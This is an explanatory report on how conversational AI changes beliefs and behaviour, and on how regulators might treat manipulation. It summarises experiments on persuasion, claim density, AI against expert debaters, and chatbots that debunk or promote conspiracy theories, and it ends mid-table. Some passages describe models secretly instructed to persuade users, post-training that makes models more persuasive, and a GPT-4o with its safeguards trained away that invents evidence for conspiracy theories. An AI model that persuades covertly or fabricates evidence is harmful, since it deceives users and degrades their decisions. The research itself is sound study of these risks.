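# Persuasion and behaviour change by present-day AI systems and how regulation addresses them

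## What persuasion and manipulation mean and how they are measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. It can take the form of advertisements, posts or generated videos, but most recent research concerns conversations in which a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini changes a person's view of a policy, product or candidate within a few minutes. The person may end up better informed or cheated. Governments have begun to regulate this kind of influence without waiting for AI to surpass humans in general ability, and they need a reason for acting this early.

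In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, 2023). The post gave no evidence. The prediction of superhuman persuasion has since come true for written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI moves opinions further than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. By October 2025, Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025).

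The case for early rules does not depend on AI systems having superhuman skill at persuasion. A persuader's total effect is roughly the number of people reached times the average change in each, and software makes it easy to reach more people. Campaigns and frauds have always had to find people to talk to their targets. The debaters in the 2026 experiments took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems sent 294 words in under a second. An operator can run thousands of such AI conversations at once, at any hour.

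The argument from cost is weaker than it looks. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, cited in Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. The saving is modest because a campaign still has to find people willing to talk to the chatbot, and Simon considers attention the real bottleneck. This objection is weaker for assistants that people already choose to open.

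*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) points to features of chatbots that leaflets and television advertisements lack. A chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, and over many conversations it can influence someone in steps too small to notice. Chatbots also hold far too many conversations for people to review.

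### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Google DeepMind's later experiments build on definitions from El-Sayed and colleagues. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or undermines the person's capacity to reason. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) illustrates the difference with two AI models. One gives a user the facts they need to make a good decision about healthcare, and the other uses fear to push the user into a decision that damages their health.

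El-Sayed and colleagues borrow a further distinction from bioethics. Manipulation can bypass reason by working outside a person's awareness, or counter it by stirring up a fear or desire that the person can feel but that runs against their considered judgement. For AI, they define manipulation by the output, regardless of the speaker's state of mind. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to convince the user, it exploits cognitive biases (predictable errors that come from mental shortcuts) or misrepresents information, and it does so in a way likely to degrade the user's decision-making.

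Deception is a form of manipulation that plants a false belief. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of someone who wants the house cleaned and falsely tells their partner that their mother is coming to visit. The partner then makes a sensible decision based on a false premise. Coercion removes options, as when a threat leaves compliance as the only reasonable course, and the victim usually knows it is happening. Nudging, a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, means presenting a choice in a way that makes people more likely to pick one option, for instance by making saving for retirement the default.

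Manipulation can wrong a person in two ways, and a regulator has to prove different things for each. Process harm is the wrong done by using a manipulative method, whether or not it works. If a chatbot tells a lonely user that cancelling a subscription would be a betrayal, and the user cancels anyway, the user has lost nothing, but the chatbot still used guilt instead of reasons. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if influence succeeds, and honest methods can cause it too. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, an AI system uses rational persuasion to get someone onto a healthier diet, and the person then develops an eating disorder.

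A rule against process harm can apply before anyone gets hurt, but enforcers must be able to recognise the manipulative method. A rule against outcome harm requires an actual or likely injury and a causal link between it and the conversation. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI requires actual or likely significant harm, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

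### Where the boundary is disputed

Philosophers do not agree on what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most proposals into three families, and each has counterexamples.

Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason. A strict reading of this definition covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages, and excludes guilt trips because the target still deliberates. A loose reading, which counts any influence other than argument, includes graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing well for an interview. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery that induces a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason. This covers Iago's treatment of Othello, but not nagging or peer pressure, because nobody is fooled. A third group counts pressure that stops short of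 coercion, which covers nagging, but most of them claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation among several.

Susser and colleagues stay close to the trickery view, defining manipulation as hidden influence that targets a weakness in someone's decision-making. In their view, people can weigh an influence like any other once they see it. Some object that guilt trips are often obvious, and they reply that the manipulator in such cases has probably tried to hide the strategy and failed. That reply is hard to apply to the encyclopedia's example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, because the aim is plain from the start. Telling users what a chatbot is trying to do would remove much of the manipulation if concealment is what matters, but a fully labelled chatbot can still manipulate if pressure counts as well.

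People disagree for similar reasons about whether nudges are manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of the equivalent 10% fatality rate. To decide whether a surgeon who picks the first wording has manipulated anyone, Susser and colleagues would ask whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a bias or corrects one. They do not consider nutrition labels manipulative, but they think placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria may be.

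Manipulation may have no clear boundary. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that cases shade gradually from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their own distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", since a fitness coach, for example, may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. This makes it harder to legislate against manipulation, but not impossible. Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms that governments should regulate.

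Another dispute that bears directly on AI is whether manipulation is wrong when it helps its target. For example, a friend might use a manipulative tactic to stop a woman from returning to an abusive partner. Many philosophers would say that the friend still does some wrong, even if the benefit outweighs it, because honest means would have been better. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does process harm. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because so much of it just helps social interactions go smoothly.

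The other dispute is about whether manipulation requires intent, as Susser and colleagues hold. Suppose an algorithm tests many messages and keeps those that raise sales, and these turn out to play on anxiety, though no person chose that tactic. One could drop the requirement of intent, deny that this is manipulation, or say that software manipulates only in a looser sense. Another proposal is that the fault lies in carelessness about how an influence works. A law that requires proof of intent would miss much of the accidental persuasion that Altman worries about, while a definition based on outputs would cover more of it.

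### What shapes a chatbot's behaviour

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. This initial training gives it knowledge and fluency. Developers then apply post-training, further training that shapes how the model responds, including how polite it is, what it refuses and how forcefully it argues.

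Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used post-training to make models more persuasive. They trained one model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the listener's views. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, then drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and the system sent the one predicted to persuade most. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9 on a 100-point scale, matching or exceeding that of a 2024 version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model of that size, so rules that bind only the biggest developers would not cover it.

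Writing a system prompt takes far less work. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator gives a model and that users usually do not see. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments that used a system prompt to instruct the model to persuade each participant to sign a petition without revealing that aim. With a different prompt, the same model could have tutored participants in chemistry through an identical chat window.

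### How an experiment measures influence

Most experiments on AI persuasion share a design, and the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is typical. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on three items, each scored from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them or to a comparison group. Afterwards, everyone answered the same items again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final scores. The starting scores mainly make that estimate more precise.

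Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a difference between them at the end reflects the conversation and some chance variation. Dropouts can bias this comparison if more people leave one group than the other. In the 2025 study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out, depending on the part of the study. The dropouts were somewhat uneven across groups, so the researchers reran the analysis as if the missing people had not changed their minds, and the main results held.

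The meaning of a result depends on the comparison group. An active control group also talks to an AI, but about an unrelated, neutral subject; in the petition experiments these included recycling, fluoride and antibiotics. Both groups chat with a machine and answer the same questions twice, so only the persuasive content differs. Akbulut and colleagues instead had their comparison group read cards with one-sided information. Their results therefore show what a conversation adds to reading such cards, and are not comparable with effects measured against a neutral chat.

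Researchers who collect many measures can nearly always find one that changed. To guard against this, they preregister their studies by publishing their hypotheses, outcome measures and planned analyses before they gather data. Anything added later carries less weight. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the main comparisons in their 2026 study, but not the follow-up survey months later.

In a made-up experiment, both groups start at an average of 50 out of 100. The treated group ends at 62 and the control group at 52. The treated group rises by 12 points, but the control group rises by 2 without any persuasion, so the effect is 62 − 52 = 10 percentage points on the attitude scale.

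It is tempting to conclude that 10% of people changed sides. The average cannot show that. If scores above 50 count as support, all of these patterns among 100 treated people produce the same 10-point effect:

| Scores without persuasion | Scores after persuasion | Mean shift | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at 52 | All 100 at 62 | 10 points | 0 |
| 20 at 20, 80 at 60 | 20 at 70, 80 at 60 | 10 points | 20 |
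| 50 at 45, 50 at 59 | 50 at 55, 50 at 69 | 10 points | 50 |

Careful studies therefore report changes of side separately. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who had first opposed a position supported it after talking with AI, though a few of them might have crossed the midpoint on a second rating without the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a flip in belief, in which someone crosses 50 towards the model's side, from a strengthening, such as a move from 60 to 90.

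Percentage points can also refer to the share of people who act. If 40% of a control group and 50% of a treated group sign a petition, the effect is again 10 points, but here that means ten more signatures per hundred people. Akbulut and colleagues report such results as odds ratios, which can make the same effect look larger. In this example, the odds of signing are 40 to 60 in the control group and 50 to 50 in the treated group, so the odds ratio is 1.5.

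These figures don't show how the model got its result. A 10-point shift could come from good evidence, invented statistics or fear. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure efficacy (how far people's beliefs or behaviour change) separately from propensity (how often the model uses manipulative tactics). To measure propensity, they had a second language model search the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency, and checked its judgements against human ratings.

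Outcome harm is harder to study because researchers cannot ethically do serious harm to volunteers. They measure minor outcomes instead, such as a donation from a bonus payment or a preference for a fictional dietary supplement. King cautions that behaviour in these experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

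## How conversation with AI changes opinions

In a typical experiment, researchers use the system prompt to instruct the model to persuade a user of a position, such as support for a higher minimum wage. The user first rates her agreement with the position. Suppose she then writes that small shops could not afford to pay more. Almost at once, the model replies with several paragraphs that acknowledge the worry, describe what happened to jobs and prices in places that raised the minimum wage, and end with a question. When she objects again, it responds with more specifics about that objection. After six or seven exchanges, she rates her agreement again.

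Experiments suggest that AI models tend to persuade best when they make many specific factual claims, and they can make far more of them in a few minutes than a person can type. Tailoring messages to each person's psychology, the focus of much of the early worry about AI persuasion, appears to matter less. The evidence that factual claims explain the persuasion is good but has gaps, and some newer models do not fit this explanation.

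### What makes a model more persuasive

In the largest study, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from UK adults who talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. On a 100-point scale, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. Among those who disagreed at the start, the effect was 15.2 points.

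The researchers varied the models, their post-training and their instructions, which let them estimate what each contributed:

| Change | Added effect (points on a 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
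| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (companies' own models) | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a bare instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

The researchers gave a range of open models identical post-training to isolate the effect of size, and larger models were reliably more persuasive. Size did not reliably predict persuasion among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are probably much larger. It was also more persuasive than the earlier GPT-4o, which is thought to be the same size, and outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed between the two. An update can evidently make an assistant much more persuasive, whether or not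 anyone intended it, and a rule that identifies risky models by their computing power would not detect that change.

Post-training aimed at persuasion had mixed results. One method, in which a second model scores candidate replies, brought the small Llama model level with GPT-4o, but it helped open models much more than companies' own models. The researchers suspect that the companies' models produce such similar candidates that choosing among them gains little. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect.

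The instructions covered eight strategies. The most effective was to provide facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 points with the basic prompt ("Be as persuasive as you can") to 10.6. The second best raised it by only 1.4 points. Two techniques that political scientists regard well did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences. These techniques may still work when people use them, since listeners may find a machine's empathy less convincing, as the researchers acknowledge.

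Personal information helped very little. In some conditions, the researchers gave the model the participant's starting score and their written reasons for it. In others, they also used nine details such as age, ideology and party when training the model or selecting its replies. No version of this tailoring added more than one point. Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments, so the result suggests that arguments that work on one person mostly work on others too.

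Reading a 200-word message produced about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. A message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and one from GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. The rest of the effect may come from the model's answers to objections or from the greater amount of text that a seven-turn conversation usually contains. The experiment did not separate these two explanations. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

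The researchers estimated that a persuader who combined the best model, prompt, post-training and personal information would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The accuracy of the claims fell in these conditions.

### Candidates as well as policies

Conversation with AI can shift opinions about political candidates, which many people hold more strongly than opinions about policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by around 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025),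 a commentary by Vargiu and Nai in the same journal. About a third of that increase remained a month later.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, a brief chat moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less, as reported in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The effect was much larger in Massachusetts, where chats about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinions by ten points or more.

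The gap between the presidential race and the ballot measure probably reflects how much people already knew. By late 2024, few Americans had much left to learn about Trump, but many had never thought about the law on psychedelics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier campaign research in which information persuaded voters more easily when it was about candidates they knew less about. Lin and colleagues' other results also fit this explanation. Their models did better when they discussed a candidate's policies rather than personality, and supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success of the 27 strategies.

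Vargiu and Nai compare these effects with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is rough because the advertising figure is a share of voters, while the chatbot figure is a movement on a rating scale. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This makes the setting artificial, but it also means the effect occurred despite any resistance the warning created.

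### AI against skilled human persuaders

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with several groups of people to test whether a model does better than a capable person would, which the evidence above does not show. Participants typed to a partner about one of ten UK policies for a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell them whether the partner was human. The AI systems were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and all were given the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to use facts. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

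The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. Before the contest, they ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations, then invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. A separate group of ordinary online workers provided a baseline. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and the other groups had to argue the same ones. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

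| Persuaders | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; top prize £1,000; about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; top prize £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
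| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; top prize £1,000; about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice; 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Tournament winners and debaters were paid for each conversation according to how well they did against the AI. Matching it would have earned them £15 each time, but they averaged about £8 because they did worse.

Skill matters among humans, since the debaters moved opinions almost twice as far as the online workers did. But the researchers found no evidence that any individual beat the AI. They estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two studies, and the highest was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average in those studies. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader, so they repeated the analysis without that adjustment.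 Three of the 318 estimates were then significantly higher than the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who began further from the position being argued and among those who knew less about the issue. In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, so trying to compete on facts does not explain why the humans did worse.

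To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. This favoured the AI, because a real campaigner could paste in a prepared answer. All the persuaders were strangers to their listeners, so the results do not show that AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the machine

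To try to close the gap, the researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them argue with the AI, read its instructions, and see how far they had persuaded the listener in each of their earlier conversations. It also showed them what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

The debaters learned to imitate it to some extent. They wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect reached 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the improvement of about one point was within the margin of error. AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 compares the debaters with the AI in their own study, while the 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average over three studies.)

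Slowing the AI had a much larger effect. In another condition, the researchers made the models write at roughly the length and speed of a debater, about 55 words after a wait of about 92 seconds. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the limit each day to bring the overall average to the target. For example, if messages in the first half of the conversations had averaged 61 words against a target of 51, the limit for the second half would have been 41.

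Under these limits, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits removed the AI's entire lead of 4.2 points.

This is the strongest evidence about the source of AI's advantage, because the researchers randomly assigned the limits on message length and speed. It suggests that the models have no rhetorical skill that champion debaters lack. The debaters may even have been slightly more persuasive per message, since their conversations averaged 4.7 turns and the slowed AI's averaged 6.4. But the experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show whether the AI would have kept its advantage if only one had been limited.

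It also leaves open what happens in spoken conversation. People speak much faster than they type, so an advantage that depends on typing speed might shrink in a phone call. But much campaigning already happens by text message, where the advantage applies directly.

### The number of claims as an explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that speed and length matter because they let the AI make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation (its claim density), and the slowed AI made about 12.

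In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompting strategies and found that those that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. A language model counted the claims, and professional fact-checkers validated a sample of its counts. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. The number of claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the study's conditions, and for 75% among companies' own models.

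Listeners' ratings in the 2026 experiments also suggest that the AI persuaded people through the information it gave. When the researchers slowed the AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much, and the AI seemed more human.

Across 13 experimental conditions, human and AI, the average number of claims correlated strongly with the average persuasive effect. The researchers fitted a straight line to the 13 points, with claims on a logarithmic scale, and got an R² of 0.89. This means the line accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Each doubling counts equally on a logarithmic scale, so the line predicts the same gain from going from 5 claims to 10 as from going from 20 to 40.

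The same fitted line describes how persuasion varies with the number of claims for both human and AI persuaders. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was human made no reliable difference. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is evidence against the idea that people simply give in to long messages.

The R² of 0.89 describes how well claims explain the differences between 13 averages, each taken over hundreds of conversations. It does not mean that claims explain 89% of why one person changes their mind and another does not, because averaging removes nearly all the differences between individuals. With only 13 points, the figure is also imprecise. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.67 to 0.97, and even that assumes the conditions are independent, although some involved the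 same debaters.

The correlation also does not establish a cause. The conditions with many claims also had faster replies, longer messages and a machine writing them. An experiment could separate these factors by randomly varying only the number of claims while holding length and speed constant. The speed-and-length limit comes close, but it changed speed, length and the number of claims together.

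Two results in the studies themselves suggest that something else is at work too:

- In 2025, the method of picking the most persuasive reply added 2.3 points to the open models but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about a third of a point.
- A 54% increase of about 1.6 claims implies that the coached debaters went from roughly three claims per conversation to between four and five. They still tied with a slowed AI that made 12.

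The debaters must have made up the difference some other way, perhaps by choosing better claims or connecting them to what the listener had said. Claim density is a good explanation of why AI is more persuasive than people on average, but it doesn't explain much about why a particular argument works.

It is also unclear why the number of claims should matter. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which their data cannot distinguish. Each additional claim may persuade people a little more. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without evaluating each one.

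Whether persuasion is rational or manipulative depends on whether the listener can inspect the reasons. A listener who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes, more than two a minute, can't check them while also composing replies. She is still responding to evidence if she weighs the claims without verifying them, but if she is only impressed by how many there are, the conversation looks much less like an exchange of reasons.

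### Models that persuade less when told to use facts

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that an instruction to use facts does not make every model more persuasive. They tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 Americans in two experiments. The topics were a $15 federal minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Half the chatbots received a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half received the information prompt that had done best in the 2025 *Science* study.

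The results from their second experiment, in November 2025, show the share of people who moved to the chatbot's side. These are therefore not comparable with points on an attitude scale:

| Model | Plain prompt (percentage points) | Information prompt (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

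With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models, but the instruction to use facts nearly halved its effect. GPT-4.1 showed a smaller drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 points to 12.7. The gains for Claude and Grok are less certain, because in the first experiment they were under one point each, well within the margin of error. Averaged over all the models, the instruction made no clear difference.

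To find out why, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for the use of ten persuasion strategies. Opinions changed most in conversations where the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, which GPT-5 did unusually often when given the plain prompt. They changed less in conversations with open argument and rebuttal. Citing more explicit sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes.

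These associations are weak evidence about causes, as the researchers warn. A chatbot may well suggest calling a representative because the user has already been persuaded, and argue harder because the user is resisting. The 1-to-5 ratings also measure how prominent evidence is in a conversation, not claim density. A conversation can contain dozens of checkable claims without naming a source.

Message length may explain part of the disagreement. The chatbots in the second experiment wrote a median of 757 words over seven turns, or a little over 100 words per turn. The AI in the 2026 contest with debaters wrote almost three times as much. If persuasion depends on the total number of claims, an instruction to use facts will increase persuasion less when a model writes short replies. This is a guess, since Chen and colleagues did not count claims.

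Chen and colleagues suggest that the models differ. That is plausible, but the developer alone cannot explain the difference, because in the 2025 study two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, gained the most from being told to use facts. Chen and colleagues also question Lin and colleagues' evidence that facts are important, which came partly from forbidding the model to use any. Such a ban may simply make a model worse at conversation.

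The dispute is far more about how AI persuades than about whether it does. In the first experiment, all four chatbots persuaded more people than a professional campaign video did. On immigration, the chatbots shifted support by 20.3 percentage points on average, and the video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but the researchers adapted the 5.9 from an earlier study because a technical fault had blanked the video. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, so the chatbots' advantage comes partly from having people's attention for longer.

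Every model in the contest with human experts, including two from OpenAI, received the information prompt. If that prompt does hold back some models, the contest may have understated what AI can do.

### Why earlier studies found no lead

A year or so before these results, the evidence suggested that language models and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the results of seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models directly with humans. It converted the results to a common unit, Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The pooled difference was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), well below the 0.2 that is conventionally considered small.

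About three-quarters of the variation between the estimates behind that average came from real differences between the studies and not from chance, so there may be no single effect. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the differences by model, format and subject, but they had only 12 estimates. Their combined analysis suggests that conversation favours AI more than single messages do. It also suggests that GPT-3 persuades better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe and probably means that 12 estimates were too few for this analysis.

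The format of the older studies explains much of the gap. Seven of the 12 estimates compared single written messages, with no conversation. A person can take as long as necessary to write such a message, and the reader never sees how long it took, so speed gives AI no advantage. When the text is also short, the ability to write a lot doesn't help either. The 2026 experiments removed those advantages from much newer models and found the same parity.

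The models and their instructions have also changed. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the studies tested systems from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Five of the estimates did involve conversation, so format cannot be the whole explanation. Two of these came from an earlier project by Chen, Kalla, Le and others, which found no significant difference between an older Claude model and campaign videos. When Chen and colleagues used a very similar design again with newer models, the chatbots were clearly more persuasive than the videos.

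They attribute this to the general progress of AI. But the 2025 *Science* study found that post-training could matter more than a hundredfold increase in computing power, so newer models are not necessarily more persuasive. Grok 4, for example, trailed its rivals in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments despite its high scores on other tests.

The older studies also varied in the human persuasion they compared AI with, which included online workers, pro-vaccination messages, propaganda articles and campaign videos. Two of the 12 estimates measured only how persuasive readers thought a message was, so "as persuasive as a human" meant something different from study to study. The 2026 contest used one task and one scale for every group, which makes its ranking much easier to interpret, but it covers only typed conversations between strangers who were paid to take part.

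## Persuasion with false claims

If AI persuades people mainly by making many factual claims, it matters whether false claims persuade as well as true ones. Experiments so far give only limited support to the idea that true claims have an advantage. They could have one because more and better evidence supports them and because people may notice when a chatbot makes something up. But a model that is allowed to lie can raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as a model arguing against the theory can lower it.

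### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provided encouraging first evidence that AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts to change these beliefs with facts had failed because they were too generic. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and a standard rebuttal doesn't address the particular evidence that convinced them. Many psychologists had instead thought that facts could do little, because people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy needs such as certainty or a sense of control.

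In one study, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. In the treated group, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo received each person's account and tried to talk them out of the theory over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. The control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Both differences are roughly a fifth of people's initial belief.

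Two months later, the effect had not measurably faded. It was smaller among people who called the theory highly important to their view of the world, but even the most committed moved by 5.8 points. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

These figures come from the original paper, which has since needed correction. In June 2026, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* announced that the journal *Science* was evaluating problems with the data. The researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 2,044 believers and still report a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan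 Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

Later work suggests that the chatbot persuades people mainly through facts, and that it matters little who presents them. *Just the facts* reports an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation, in which the chatbot still reduced belief in conspiracy theories after most of the changes. It also reduced belief when researchers presented it as a human expert (*AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*).

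Researchers have since tried the method on more difficult beliefs. Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Talking with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced their belief, and those who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably. In their report for the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, the researchers say they had expected this to be a particularly hard test because prejudice may itself drive the belief. Uko's *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (2026) reports that chatbots can also counter emerging conspiracy theories before people become attached to them.

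Chatbots that debunk false claims will not persuade everyone equally, and the people with the most to learn may be the least inclined to believe them. In the 2024 experiments, people who trusted AI and public institutions changed their minds more. In Wang's (2026) *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Americans checked climate claims with ChatGPT, and those who already accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible.

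### Arguing for the conspiracy theory

The same method can serve the opposite purpose. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only participants who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

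In Study 1, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards trained away. They told it to argue as a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence. Study 2 repeated this with the ordinary GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time, and Study 3 added an instruction to be accurate.

| Study | Change in belief when told to promote | Change in belief when told to debunk | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
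|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards (1,092 people) | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
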